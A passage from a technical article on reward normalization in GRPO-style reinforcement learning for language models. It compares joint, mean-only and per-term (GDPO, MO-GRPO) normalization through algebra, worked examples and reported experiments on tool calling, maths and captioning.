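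Hu and colleagues also distinguish the size of the advantages from the relative weights of the reward terms, a distinction other papers tend to blur. All rollouts in the group share one divisor, so dividing changes the size of the advantages but leaves the relative weights, in raw units, as the developer wrote them. Rollout B shows the effect of the divisor alone. Its total is 0.5 above the group mean on both scales, but its advantage is 0.45 on one and 1.24 on the other. The change of sign for A comes from the sum, since dividing by a positive number can't change the sign of a deviation.

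Girgis and colleagues write that, under joint normalization, changing the weight of one constraint also changes the relative weighting of the main reward and the other constraints. Within one group, this is wrong, or at least loosely put. A larger penalty weight usually increases the divisor, but every term is divided by the same number, so the ratios between the other terms stay the same. The formula they derive for the effect of a weight confirms this. One part of the formula adds more of the constraint's influence, and the other is a multiple of the group's whole update, so it can only lengthen or shorten that update.

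However, their claim can be correct across a batch of many groups. Suppose the tests and a penalty both vary in one group, while only the judge's grade varies in another. Raising the penalty's weight enlarges the divisor in the first group but not in the second. The tests then have less influence over the batch relative to the judge, although the developer didn't change the weight of either.

The divisor also affects how much each prompt contributes. For a single reward of 0 or 1, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* shows that a group's update under GRPO is the contrast between its correct and incorrect rollouts, multiplied by the group's standard deviation σ. Under mean-only normalization, the multiplier is σ². For a given contrast, a group with one success in eight contributes 66% as much as an evenly split group under GRPO, but only 44% under mean-only normalization.

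### When all rollouts tie on the tests

Suppose all four rollouts pass the tests and keep their intent grades of 4, 6, 8 and 6. The test result adds the same amount to each total, so subtracting the mean removes it. If the intent term has weight w, the deviations are −2w, 0, 2w and 0, and their standard deviation is 1.41w. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels w, so the advantages are −1.41, 0, 1.41 and 0 whether w is 0.1 or 0.01.

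Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, give the exact formula for such a group. With q as the score on the one term that varies,

Aᵢ = (qᵢ − mean(q)) / (sd(q) + ε/w)

where ε is a tiny constant that the training code adds to the divisor to prevent division by zero. The weight appears only next to ε, so it has almost no effect unless it is extremely small.

Several groups have derived this cancellation, often when trying to shorten a model's reasoning. *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025) considers a prompt on which every answer is correct and the length penalty spreads the rewards evenly between 1 − α and 1. The shortest answer then gets an advantage of √3, or about 1.73, for any value of α. *LEAD* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives the cancellation for any length reward and notes that it also occurs when every answer is wrong.

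The penalty's weight still matters in a mixed group, where some rollouts pass the tests and others fail. If four of eight rollouts pass and two of those four incur a penalty of 0.1, the advantages of a penalized success and a clean one differ by 0.21. Cutting the penalty to 0.01 reduces that difference to 0.02. If all eight pass and four incur the penalty, the difference is 2 with either penalty. Making the penalty ten times smaller therefore weakens it about tenfold in mixed groups but not at all in groups where the test results are tied. As the weight approaches zero, the term's overall influence falls toward what it has in tied groups, until the standard deviation in those groups is so small that ε dominates the denominator.

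Tied groups are common. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* estimates that 44% of groups of eight answers would be all correct or all incorrect on Big-Math, a dataset of 215,608 maths problems with measured success rates. Once the developer adds a judge score or a length penalty to the reward, these groups contribute advantages of the same typical size as any other group, and the added term alone determines those advantages.

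Normalizing the summed reward weakens a safeguard that many recipes depend on, keeping the secondary terms too small to outweigh correctness. Gwak and Ritter train a model without an answer key, giving +1 to answers that agree with the majority and −1 to the rest. A bonus for reasoning style can change the reward by at most 0.05, so it can never move a minority answer above a majority one. But when a group is unanimous, only the bonus varies, and normalization scales its small differences up to advantages with a standard deviation of about one. If the unanimous answer is wrong, the bonus rewards some wrong responses over others.

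Whether this is harmful depends on the term. In a group where every rollout failed, a length penalty teaches the model to produce shorter failed attempts. An intent term in the same group favours the attempt that best respected the user's limits, which seems reasonable to learn. In a group where every rollout passed, it favours the fix that stayed closest to the request. Because the weight cancels in these groups, the intent term has its full influence on many prompts even if the developer gave it a low weight. That may help users if the judge is reliable, but if its grades are mostly noise, the model learns from the noise at full strength.

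The cancellation also seems to matter in training. *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* mainly uses a method that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. With that method, a larger α reliably shortens answers but somewhat lowers accuracy. When the researchers added the division, response length fell rapidly and accuracy dropped sharply.

Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *TAR*, report a similar pattern for agents that can search the web to answer questions about images. Without a search penalty, their 9-billion-parameter model searched on 98.7% of the questions and got 53.3% right. They tried three existing ways of penalizing searches, each at three strengths. Even the mildest settings, one of which subtracted just 0.01 per tool call, cut the search rate to between 33% and 47% and accuracy to between 44% and 51%. Xu and colleagues attribute this to cancellation in groups where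 every answer is correct. Their explanation is consistent with the algebra, but they don't report runs of these methods without the division, so it is unclear how much of the drop the division caused. The penalties applied to useful searches as well as pointless ones, which could lower accuracy under any normalization.

### Conditions for the cancellation

All other terms must also have little spread in the group. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, analyses agents that receive a reward of 10 for completing a household task in a text-based game, a small reward, with a coefficient of 0.1, for predicting what they will see next, and a penalty of 0.1 for invalid actions. When every run in a group fails, the advantage depends on the two small terms, and the prediction coefficient makes a difference only if their spreads are similar. If the prediction reward varies much more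 than the penalty, its coefficient cancels, and if the penalty varies much more, the advantage follows the penalty. In Wang's training runs, which varied the coefficient tenfold, agents ended up predicting almost perfectly and completing almost no tasks.

Suppose all four rollouts pass the tests again, but D gets a formatting penalty of 0.1. With an intent weight of 0.1, the advantages of A to D are −1.18, 0.17, 1.52 and −0.51. With an intent weight of 0.01, they are 0.11, 0.55, 0.99 and −1.65. The weight now matters a great deal because the formatting penalty also varies within the group, and the weight determines how much the intent grade counts relative to that penalty. In the second case, A gets a slightly positive advantage even though it neglected the request.

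The weighted spread of the term must also be large compared with ε. Gwak and Ritter's code uses 10⁻⁶, while the trainer in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) uses 10⁻⁴. If a judge's scores have a standard deviation of 0.03 in a group and its weight is 0.01, its weighted spread is 0.0003. The larger constant then shrinks the advantages by a quarter, and the smaller one by about 0.3%. For the four rollouts with raw grades, the larger constant would halve the advantages only if the intent weight were as low as 0.00007. So ε offers little protection at any weight a developer is likely to choose.

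The size of the advantages depends on which scores are standardized together. Wang's training code treats each step of an agent's run as a separate sample and standardizes all the steps in a group together, so four runs of 50 steps give up to 200 values. With the sample standard deviation, which Wang uses, the largest possible standardized score among n values is (n − 1)/√n, which is 1.5 for four values and about 14 for 200. Wang measured advantages of 5 to 9 in either direction. The prediction rewards could add up to no more than 0.1 over a whole run, because gains and losses cancel out, but that limit doesn't apply to the advantages of individual steps.

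### Subtracting the mean without dividing

Mean-only normalization gives the advantage

Aᵢ = Σₖ wₖ (rₖᵢ − mean(rₖ))

In the group where all four rollouts pass, an intent weight of 0.1 now gives −0.2, 0, 0.2 and 0, and a weight of 0.01 gives a tenth of those values. The weight has the same effect whether or not the other terms vary. *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* uses a similar method, which subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts in the group instead of the average of all of them. The two methods differ only by a constant factor, which is 7/8 for a group of eight.

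Leaving out the division also avoids magnifying the noise in closely clustered scores. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), removing the division improved performance with noisy reward-model scores but made little difference on maths with rewards of 0 or 1. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of training techniques for reasoning models, finds that removing it makes training more stable on easy problems, where nearly all the rewards are alike. On problems where the rewards are spread out, both versions do about equally well.

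Composite rewards are more prone to this problem than a single 0-or-1 reward. If a 0-or-1 reward varies at all in a group of eight, its standard deviation is at least 0.33, so dividing by it multiplies the deviations by at most about three. The standard deviation of a judge score or length penalty has no such lower limit. When all the responses in a group get the same test result, small differences in these terms can produce a standard deviation of 0.001, and dividing by it multiplies those differences by nearly a thousand.

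However, mean-only normalization doesn't correct for differences in units. Rollout A is 1.5 below the group mean with the raw grade and 0.28 above it with the rescaled one, so its advantage changes sign again. Ichihara and colleagues prove that each term has the same correlation with the advantage as under joint normalization. Terms with a large spread dominate when the terms are added together, and skipping the division afterward doesn't change that.

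They illustrate this with a simple learning problem in which a small network repeatedly chooses among 50 options. Three scores depend on an option's true value, with random errors whose standard deviations are 10, 1 and 0.1, and the second score also has a tenth of the first subtracted from it. Both GRPO and its mean-only version learned the second and third scores slowly or not at all. The noisiest score had the most influence, although the third measured the same value a hundred times more precisely. A large spread can thus indicate a poor measurement, which neither form of normalization accounts for.

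With mean-only normalization, the overall size of the reward also matters. Multiplying every weight by ten multiplies every advantage by ten, which weakens any separate penalty for moving away from the reference model. Liu and colleagues note that without the division, a pair of rollouts with total rewards of 0 and 2 gets advantages twice as large as a pair with 0 and 1. Joint normalization erases this difference. But in their experiments, removing the division improved neither convergence nor the final results.

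The loss of influence in tied groups can be a drawback for an intent term with a low weight. If all four rollouts pass the tests, the model can learn only from the intent grade, and a weight of 0.01 makes the advantages at most 0.02. Raising the weight to learn more from these groups also makes each intent point count for more relative to a passed test in groups with mixed test results.

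## Normalizing each reward term separately

Per-term normalization puts test results and the judge's grades in the same unit before adding them. The four rollouts from the running example then get the same advantages whether the judge grades from 1 to 10 or from 0 to 1.

### GDPO step by step

GDPO first standardizes each term within the group, which gives the scores zₖᵢ defined earlier. It then multiplies each score by its term's nominal weight and adds the results. With a weight of 1 on both terms, the example comes out as follows.

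| Rollout | Tests, standardized | Intent, standardized | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (passes, grade 4) | 1 | −1.41 | −0.41 |
| B (passes, grade 6) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C (fails, grade 8) | −1 | 1.41 | 0.41 |
| D (fails, grade 6) | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Normalizing each term separately gives the order B, C, A, D. Joint normalization gave C, B, D, A with the raw grade and B, A, C, D with the rescaled grade, so the same scores and nominal weights have produced three different orderings.

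The last step rescales the summed scores across the whole batch. Subtracting the batch mean has no effect, because the standardized scores in every group already add up to zero. Dividing by the batch standard deviation does matter, since the sum of K uncorrelated terms with weights of 1 has a standard deviation of √K. Liu and colleagues report that runs without this step occasionally failed to converge. The step divides every rollout's score by the same number, so it doesn't change the rankings or the ratios between terms.

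GDPO also largely fixes a problem with joint normalization, which cancels a term's weight when the rollouts in a group tie on every other term. Suppose all four rollouts pass the tests and the intent term has a weight of 0.1. Before the batch step, GDPO's advantages are −0.14, 0, 0.14 and 0, a tenth of what joint normalization gives.

The fix depends on other groups in the batch still differing on the tests. If only 1% of them do, and the two terms are uncorrelated, the batch standard deviation falls to about 0.14, and dividing by it multiplies the intent advantages by seven. If none do, the division completely cancels the weight of 0.1. The old problem therefore returns at the batch level once the model has mastered its training prompts.

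### The collapse argument

Liu and colleagues argue against joint normalization because it gives identical advantages to groups with different scores. Their example has two rollouts and two reward terms, each scored 0 or 1, so a rollout's total is 0, 1 or 2. There are six possible pairs of totals, ignoring order. Joint normalization turns (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 2) into the same advantages, −0.71 and 0.71, and turns the three tied pairs into zeros. The value is 0.71 instead of 1 because they use the sample standard deviation. A rollout that scores higher than the other on both terms therefore gets the same advantage as one that scores higher on only one. With GDPO, (0, 1) still gives ±0.71 but (0, 2) gives ±1.41, so there are three distinct sets of advantages instead of two.

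*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of two, the extreme case, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference between the rewards. GDPO does this to each term, so its sum is a weighted vote on which rollout is better. Voting helps when the terms disagree. If one rollout satisfies only a term with weight 1 and the other satisfies only a term with weight 0.9, joint normalization gives advantages of ±0.71, as if the first were a clear winner. GDPO gives ±0.07, which seems to better reflect how close the two rewards are.

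Liu and colleagues extend the argument to three rollouts that the first term scores 1, 1, 0 and the second scores 0, 0, 1, so each total is 1. With equal weights, GDPO gives all three rollouts zero advantage, although Liu and colleagues write that the advantages would be non-zero. The second term is the complement of the first, so the two sets of standardized scores are equal and opposite, and they sum to zero for every rollout. Unequal weights would produce non-zero advantages, but they would do so under joint normalization too.

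In *BalCapRL*, an Apple paper on training models to caption images, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) extend the collapse argument to continuous judge scores. They prove that under joint normalization, with the other rollouts held fixed, a rollout's advantage depends only on its total score. In their example, two rollouts score (0.20, 0.85) and (0.82, 0.18), and a third varies. Under joint normalization, the third rollout's advantage is 1.41 if it scores (0.9, 0.9) and 1.40 if it scores (0.6, 0.7), because the other two totals are so close that any clearly better caption gets about the maximum advantage. Per-term normalization gives 1.61 and 0.66, preserving a real difference in quality that joint normalization loses. Mean-only normalization would also preserve it, with advantages of 0.52 and 0.18.

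### More distinct advantages

Liu and colleagues count the distinct sets of advantages that each method can produce. GDPO produces more, and the gap grows as they add rollouts or reward terms. They treat this as a richer training signal, but the extra distinctions help only if they match something the developer wants. Adding a different random number to each advantage would also make them all distinct, but it would teach the model nothing.

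GDPO breaks some ties that the developer asked for. If a passed test is worth 1 and an intent point is worth 0.5, rollouts B and C have the same total. Ye and colleagues would call this a loss of information, but it also follows from the weights, which let two intent points make up for a failed test. Under per-term normalization with the same weights, B gets 1 and C gets −0.29.

Per-term normalization can also distinguish rollouts by how rare their successes are. Suppose four rollouts are scored 0 or 1 on three equally weighted terms. A and B satisfy only the first term, C only the second, and D only the third. Joint normalization gives all four an advantage of zero. Per-term normalization gives A and B −0.15 and gives C and D 0.15, because fewer rollouts satisfied the second and third terms. Rewarding uncommon successes may help a model explore, but the developer's weights don't specify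 that preference. GDPO did better than joint normalization in Liu and colleagues' experiments, but we can't tell from the number of distinct advantages which of GDPO's effects was responsible.

### What dividing by the spread costs

Writing the per-term advantage in raw scores shows what the developer gives up:

Aᵢ = Σₖ (wₖ / sd(rₖ)) (rₖᵢ − mean(rₖ))

One raw point on term k is now worth the term's weight divided by its standard deviation in that group. In the example, the standard deviation is 0.5 for the tests and 1.41 for the grades, so a passed test is worth 2 and an intent point 0.71. An intent point is therefore worth about 0.35 of a passed test. This ratio happens to fall between 0.25 and 0.5, the range that puts B first and C second, but it depends on how the four sampled attempts differed, not on a choice by the developer. Another group for the same prompt would give a different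 ratio.

Joint normalization preserves the ratio between raw points but lets the effective weights vary. Per-term normalization does the reverse, and no method can fix both unless the spreads stay constant. According to *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, when the statistics are held fixed, GDPO maximizes a weighted sum of the expected rewards. Each term's weight is wₖ/σₖ(x), which changes from prompt to prompt because σₖ(x) is the term's standard deviation on prompt x.

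Girgis and colleagues recommend per-term normalization for enforcing constraints, though they concede that it does not exactly preserve the original objective. They accept this because each constraint's multiplier then acts on a standardized score, and no shared divisor couples one multiplier to the others. Hu and colleagues instead keep the ratio between raw points as written. Their method, CorrGRPO, divides the weighted sum of raw scores by the square root of the sum of all the correlations between terms, including each term's correlation of 1 with itself. A term with a large scale no longer controls the divisor, but it still controls the sum. With the raw grades, CorrGRPO would rank the four rollouts C, B, D, A, as joint normalization does.

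Many recipes give secondary terms a small range to keep failed attempts below successful ones. Per-term normalization removes this safeguard because the division restores the range, but limiting the weight can still work. In a group of n rollouts, two standardized scores can differ by at most √(2n), while the standardized scores for passing and failing a 0-or-1 test differ by at least 2. A second term therefore can't raise a failed rollout above a successful one if its weight is below √(2/n) times the weight of the tests. This limit is 0.71 for a group of four, 0.5 for eight, and 0.18 for 64. In the running example, the order changes exactly at the limit, with rollout A just above C at an intent weight of 0.70 and just below at 0.72. With more secondary terms, the limit applies to the sum of their weights.

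### Success rates and the arcsine

For a term scored 0 or 1, the effect of the division has a simple form. Let p be the probability that the model succeeds on a prompt, and let ∇p be the change in the model's parameters that raises p fastest. Without any division, the term pushes the parameters along w∇p. In a large group its standard deviation is close to √(p(1 − p)), so per-term normalization changes the push to

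w∇p / √(p(1 − p))

The derivative of 2·arcsin(√p) with respect to p is 1/√(p(1 − p)), so by the chain rule, the push is the gradient of w·2·arcsin(√p). Training therefore performs gradient ascent on the arcsine transform of the success rate instead of the rate itself, separately for each 0-or-1 term.

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, derive this for ordinary GRPO with a single reward, and *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) derives the same formula differently. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer the arcsine to the plain success rate, but little reason to worry about it, since both objectives have the same maximum.

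Their reassurance covers only one reward. With two competing terms, the transform can change which model scores higher. Suppose one version of a model passes the tests half the time and respects the user's limits 95% of the time, while another does each 75% of the time. With equal weights, the plain success rates add up to 1.45 for the first version and 1.50 for the second, so the second scores higher. The arcsine transforms add up to 4.26 and 4.19, so the first scores higher. The transform is steep near 0 and 1, so the last few percentage points on a nearly solved term count for more than the same gain on a half-solved one. A developer might well want that for a user's limits, but probably not for a formatting rule.

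The formula overstates the effect for the small groups that developers use. It multiplies the push by ten at a success rate of 1% and by two at 50%, but at 1% most groups of eight contain no success and contribute nothing. Davis and Recht's exact expression for finite groups gives a multiplier of about 2.6 at 1% and 1.9 at 50% for groups of eight, so the multiplier at 1% is only 1.4 times the one at 50%, rather than 5 times. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* notes that in groups of four, the sample standard deviation of a 0-or-1 score is either 0.50 or 0.58 when it isn't zero, and concludes that the reweighting matters mainly for continuous rewards.

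### A single violation in a group of eight

A modest average effect can still hide large advantages in particular groups. Suppose one rollout in eight makes an edit that the user ruled out and incurs a penalty of c, while the other seven score zero. The group mean is −c/8 and the standard deviation is c√7/8. The violator lies 7c/8 below the mean, so its standardized score is

(−7c/8) / (c√7/8) = −√7 ≈ −2.65

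and the others get 0.38 each. The size of the penalty has cancelled. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) gives the general formula, in which the rollouts that fail a 0-or-1 check get −√(p/(1 − p)) when a share p of the group passes it. With the sample standard deviation, the lone violator gets −2.47.

The cancellation determines the sign of the advantage when the violating rollout otherwise did well. Suppose four of eight rollouts pass the tests, one of those four commits the violation, and both terms have a weight of 1. Under joint normalization with a penalty of 0.1, the violating rollout's advantage is 0.84, so training makes it more likely. Under per-term normalization, its advantage before the batch step is 1 − 2.65 = −1.65. The rollouts that failed the tests but stayed within the user's limits have an advantage of −0.62, so the update discourages them less. Changing the penalty to 0.01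 or 10 would change the violating rollout's advantage under joint normalization but not under per-term normalization.

This makes per-term normalization attractive for an intent term that covers serious but infrequent violations, which can have too little influence under joint normalization. It works less well for trivial violations. Unless the developer weights them differently, a stray blank line has as much influence as a deleted file when each is the only fault of its kind in a group. Combining them in one term with graded penalties only partly solves the problem, because the grades matter when both faults occur in the same group, but a lone blank line still gets −2.65.

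The penalty for each violation also shrinks as violations become more common. If half the group violates the rule, each violating rollout gets −1. The penalty per violation is therefore smallest on the prompts where the model violates the rule most often, although more of its rollouts receive it.

Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Meituan object in *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* that standardizing lets a single rollout dominate its group. They measured this while training Meituan's LongCat-Flash model, using the largest share of the group's total absolute advantage held by any one rollout. When a group has only one violator, that share is always one half. Division by the standard deviation can't be the cause, however, because it scales all of the group's scores on a term by the same factor and leaves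 the shares unchanged. The division only affects how much the whole group counts relative to other terms and other prompts.

Their remedy does more than rescale the scores. For each term, it sorts the scores, compresses large gaps with a logarithm, and maps the resulting positions onto a normal curve, so one extreme score has less influence. It also divides the gaps by their total within the group, so even scores that barely differ spread over the full range.

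### Near-tied judge scores

That last problem is the most serious one for judges. Suppose the judge gives the four rollouts grades of 5.8, 6.0, 6.2 and 6.0. The differences are a tenth of those in the running example, but the standardized scores are the same. C, which fails the tests, gets 0.41 and A, which passes them, gets −0.41, because the judge graded C 0.4 points higher on a ten-point scale. With these grades, joint normalization gives A 0.73 and C −0.73.

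Per-term normalization stretches small differences like these in every group, even when the rollouts' test results clearly differ. Only the constant ε in the divisor limits this stretching, and Ichihara and colleagues set it to 0.0001 in their sample code.

Small differences between a judge's scores are often noise. Fixing the judge's model version and always taking its most likely output does not remove this noise. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that judges set up this way gave varying verdicts when rerun on identical inputs. If the true quality of the rollouts has standard deviation τ and the judge's errors have standard deviation ν, error accounts for ν²/(τ² + ν²) of the variance in the standardized scores. When ν is 0.3 points, that share is about 4% if τ is 1.4 points and 50% if τ is 0.3 points. The term's total influence is the same in both cases, so as the model improves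 and its rollouts become more alike, error makes up more of that influence.

*RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a matching result for a single reward. After division by the standard deviation, the error in the estimated gradient has a lower bound inversely proportional to the variance of the reward on that prompt. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) suggests a practical way to compare noise with signal. It measures how much a judge's score for one response changes across variants with the same meaning, and argues that GRPO suffers when these changes are large relative to the true differences within a group. A developer could run that check before standardizing a judge's grades, and lower the judge's weight or skip the division if the changes are about as large as the true differences.

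### Equal influence and correlated terms

Ichihara and colleagues designed MO-GRPO so that developers wouldn't have to choose units. They prove that replacing a score r with a·r + b, where a is positive, has no effect, because the deviation from the mean and the standard deviation are both multiplied by a, and b drops out. This invariance to positive affine rescaling is convenient for learned reward models, but it doesn't extend to curved transformations such as the sigmoid. It is also why near ties are stretched, since grades from 5.8 to 6.2 are an affine rescaling of grades from 4 to 8.

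Their Theorem 2 gives the correlation between a term and the advantage. For K terms with equal weights and a large group,

Corr(rₖ, A) = (1 + Zₖ) / √(K + Y)

where Zₖ is the sum of the term's correlations with the other terms and Y is the sum of Zₖ over all the terms. If the terms are uncorrelated, every one of them has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage, regardless of its scale. Ichihara and colleagues describe this as all the rewards contributing evenly.

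Two terms have equal influence whatever their correlation ρ, because the formula reduces to √((1 + ρ)/2) for both. In the running example, ρ is −0.71, so each term has a correlation of 0.38 with the advantage. Under joint normalization, the tests had a correlation of −0.45 with the advantage when the grade was raw, and intent had a correlation of −0.49 when the grade was rescaled. Per-term normalization therefore prevents the update from working against either aim in this example.

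Before the batch step, the sum of the two normalized terms has a variance of 2 + 2ρ, where ρ is their correlation on a given prompt. The variance is 4 when the terms agree perfectly, 0.59 in the running example, and zero when they are exactly opposed. Equal weights therefore produce the weakest updates on prompts where doing what the user asked conflicts most with finishing the task. Joint normalization gives the group of responses to each prompt the same variance.

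With three or more terms, normalizing each one no longer guarantees equal influence. Suppose a developer scores whether the tests pass, whether the program runs, and whether it respects the request (the intent term). The first two have a correlation of 0.9, and the intent term is uncorrelated with either. By Theorem 2, the two task terms then each have a correlation of 0.87 with the advantage, while intent has 0.46. If intent instead has a correlation of −0.6 with each task term, its correlation with the advantage is −0.13. The update would then tend to favour rollouts that respect the request less, even though all three terms have a weight of 1. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* gives the general formula, in which a standardized term's covariance with the sum is its own weight plus the weight of every other term times their correlation, so near-duplicates increase each other's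 influence.

Whether to correct for correlation between reward terms depends on what the weights mean. If they apply to the raw rewards, two correlated terms should both count. If a weight of 0.3 on length is meant to cover only what length adds beyond accuracy, the developer has to remove the overlap first. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* takes roughly the second approach. It "whitens" the scores, transforming them into uncorrelated components, each as close as possible to one original term, and then applies the weights to those components.

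Whitening can turn a positive weight into a negative one. For two terms with weights a > b, the smaller weight becomes negative when the correlation between the terms exceeds 2ab/(a² + b²). With weights of 1 for accuracy and 0.3 for format, the threshold is 0.55. At a correlation of 0.98, the whitened weights are 2.94 and −2.01, so breaking the format increases the reward for an accurate answer. The paper reports a case of this in training, where the format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13.

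Bai and colleagues also whiten their scores, but add the results with equal weights. For two terms of equal variance, whitening only divides their sum by √(1 + ρ), which changes how much that type of task counts but not the balance between the two terms. Three of the four task types in their training run had exactly two terms. They compare methods using an efficiency measure that depends partly on how close a method comes to weighting the standardized terms equally. GDPO gets a perfect score on that part by construction, which is informative only if equal weighting was the goal.

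Equal weighting also dilutes the most important term as the developer adds others. With five uncorrelated terms, correctness has a correlation of 0.45 with the advantage, down from 1 when it was the only reward. Verma blames this dilution for the failure of a run with plain GDPO and five terms. Three variants also failed, one after running out of memory at around step 213. Verma concludes that secondary terms should count only when the answer is correct. This diagnosis is consistent with the theorem, but the summary of the logs doesn't include the weights or a matched run that changed only the normalization, so readers can't separate the effect of standardizing the terms from the effect of weighting all five too evenly.

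Ichihara and colleagues consider equal weights reasonable when the aims are equally important and the main problem is that the rewards have different scales. They warn against equal weights when priorities differ, as with safety and style, or when some reward models are less reliable than others. They propose a weighted version but leave the choice of weights to future work.

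## Experiments comparing the normalization methods

Several research groups have compared normalizations by training the same model with each one. Experiments are needed because each update changes the rollouts in the next batch, so algebra can show which rollout a method favours in one group but not what kind of model several hundred updates will produce. The language models in these experiments have between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and most of the researchers were testing their own method against ordinary GRPO.

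### Terms with very different ranges

Liu and colleagues compared joint normalization, mean-only normalization and GDPO in a tool-calling test. The model gets a question and a list of tools, and must put its reasoning, tool calls and reply in marked sections. The format term is 1 if all the sections are present and in the right order, and 0 otherwise. The correctness term compares the tool names, argument names and argument values with a reference answer, on a scale from −3 to 3. Both terms have a weight of 1, so the format term's range is a sixth of the correctness term's.

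The researchers trained two Qwen2.5 models on 4,000 questions for 100 steps, with four responses per group. They repeated each configuration five times and averaged the scores on a public function-calling benchmark from Berkeley. The other settings came from ToolRL, an earlier recipe built around ordinary GRPO, so they should suit the GRPO baseline at least as well as they suit GDPO.

| Model | Method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
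|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Untrained | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| 1.5B | Joint normalization | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| 1.5B | Mean-only normalization | 29.3% | 0% |
| 1.5B | GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3B | Untrained | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| 3B | Joint normalization | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| 3B | GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

GDPO did better on both measures at both model sizes. The experiments used five runs per method, more than most papers in this area, but the benchmark scores are reported without any measure of spread. The 0.6-point difference in format at 3B could easily be chance. The 4.3-point difference at 1.5B is more convincing because GDPO's training curves also ended higher.

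Mean-only normalization averaged 0% on format over five runs, so no run learned the format. Yet the correctness reward in those runs rose about as high as under GDPO, and higher than under joint normalization. The model learned the correctness term, which has the larger range, but did not learn the format term.

Liu and colleagues attribute this to instability from removing the division. The algebra suggests a more specific cause. If all four rollouts in a group tie on correctness and only one gets the format right, that rollout's advantage is 1.73 under joint normalization and 0.75 under mean-only normalization. If instead the rollouts tie on format, and half score 3 on correctness and half score −3, the advantages are ±1 under joint normalization and ±3 under mean-only normalization. Removing the division therefore makes the format advantage about seven times smaller relative to the correctness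 advantage. The untrained 1.5B model also rarely produces the right format. At a rate of 4.7%, about four in five groups would contain no example of it to reinforce. A larger weight on format might have fixed this, but the mean-only runs kept the weight at 1.

A separate group, Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026), found a larger benefit from per-term normalization. In *LightningRL*, they trained an 8-billion-parameter diffusion language model, which fills in many tokens at once instead of writing them one by one. One reward was 1 for a correct maths answer and −1 for a wrong one. The other, meant to make the model faster, was the number of tokens it produced per pass. They used GDPO's procedure, including the batch step, with groups of 32.

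On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the full method, which normalizes each reward term separately, reached 90.3% accuracy at 5.58 tokens per pass. Normalizing the summed reward instead gave 85.3% at 4.96 tokens. Before training, the model had 88.9% at 2.85 tokens, so normalizing the sum made it faster but less accurate. Each figure comes from the checkpoint with the best combined score for speed and accuracy, which makes the comparison less dependent on when training stopped.

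The paper's explanation is that the coarse correctness reward dominates the sum and leaves many rollouts nearly tied. If so, accuracy should have been good and speed poor, but accuracy fell by five points. The speed reward isn't limited to a narrow range, so it may well have had a larger spread than the correctness reward.

The bandit test by Ichihara and colleagues, in which a small network chooses among 50 options, isolates the effect of scale more cleanly. They ran it for 5,000 steps with groups of eight and five random seeds, and MO-GRPO found better options faster than GRPO or its mean-only version. The settings strongly favour MO-GRPO because the score with the largest spread is also the noisiest, so shrinking it removes mostly noise. If the network samples the options evenly, the advantage correlates with an option's true value at about 0.30 under joint normalization and 0.91 under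 per-term normalization. If a judge's grades barely differ, per-term normalization could amplify noise instead.

### Fixing the scale in advance

Ichihara and colleagues also asked whether normalization has to happen within each group. They tested this on English-to-Japanese translation, with one score for accuracy and one for readability. Before training, they measured each score's mean and standard deviation on an older dataset, then used those fixed values throughout the run instead of each group's own statistics.

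The fixed version did almost as well as MO-GRPO, and neither gave up accuracy to gain readability. The researchers conclude that giving each reward a reasonable scale matters more than recalculating that scale for every group. They still prefer MO-GRPO, because fixed values require a separate measurement and may not suit other data. Translation datasets from other years had different statistics, which the researchers say leads to unstable learning.

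Dividing a term by a fixed number only changes its weight, so this result means a developer could get much of the benefit by choosing better weights and leaving the rest of the algorithm alone. The other comparisons usually don't adjust the baseline's weights this way. In the tool-calling test, a format weight of 6 would have given the two terms equal ranges. Joint normalization with measured weights might have closed some or all of the gap with GDPO.

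The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that per-term normalization beats a carelessly weighted sum than that it beats a well-weighted one. An advantage over careless weighting may be enough for a developer who has no time to tune the weights.

### Terms with the same range

In the maths experiments by Liu and colleagues, the correctness term is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The length term is 1 for a response of at most 4,000 tokens and 0 for a longer one. The two terms have the same range, so mismatched ranges can't explain the results. Both have a weight of 1 in the main comparison. The researchers trained three models on 40,000 competition problems for 500 steps, with groups of 16. They then sampled 16 answers to each test question, allowing up to 32,000 tokens per answer.

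The table shows the results for AIME, a difficult American competition, and the average accuracy over all five test sets.

| Model | Measure | Untrained | Joint normalization | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | AIME accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | AIME answers over the limit | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| | Average accuracy, five tests | 51.7% | 51.8% | 55.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | AIME accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
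| | AIME answers over the limit | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| | Average accuracy, five tests | 68.0% | 68.3% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | AIME accuracy | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |
| | AIME answers over the limit | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| | Average accuracy, five tests | 71.8% | 70.6% | 70.9% |

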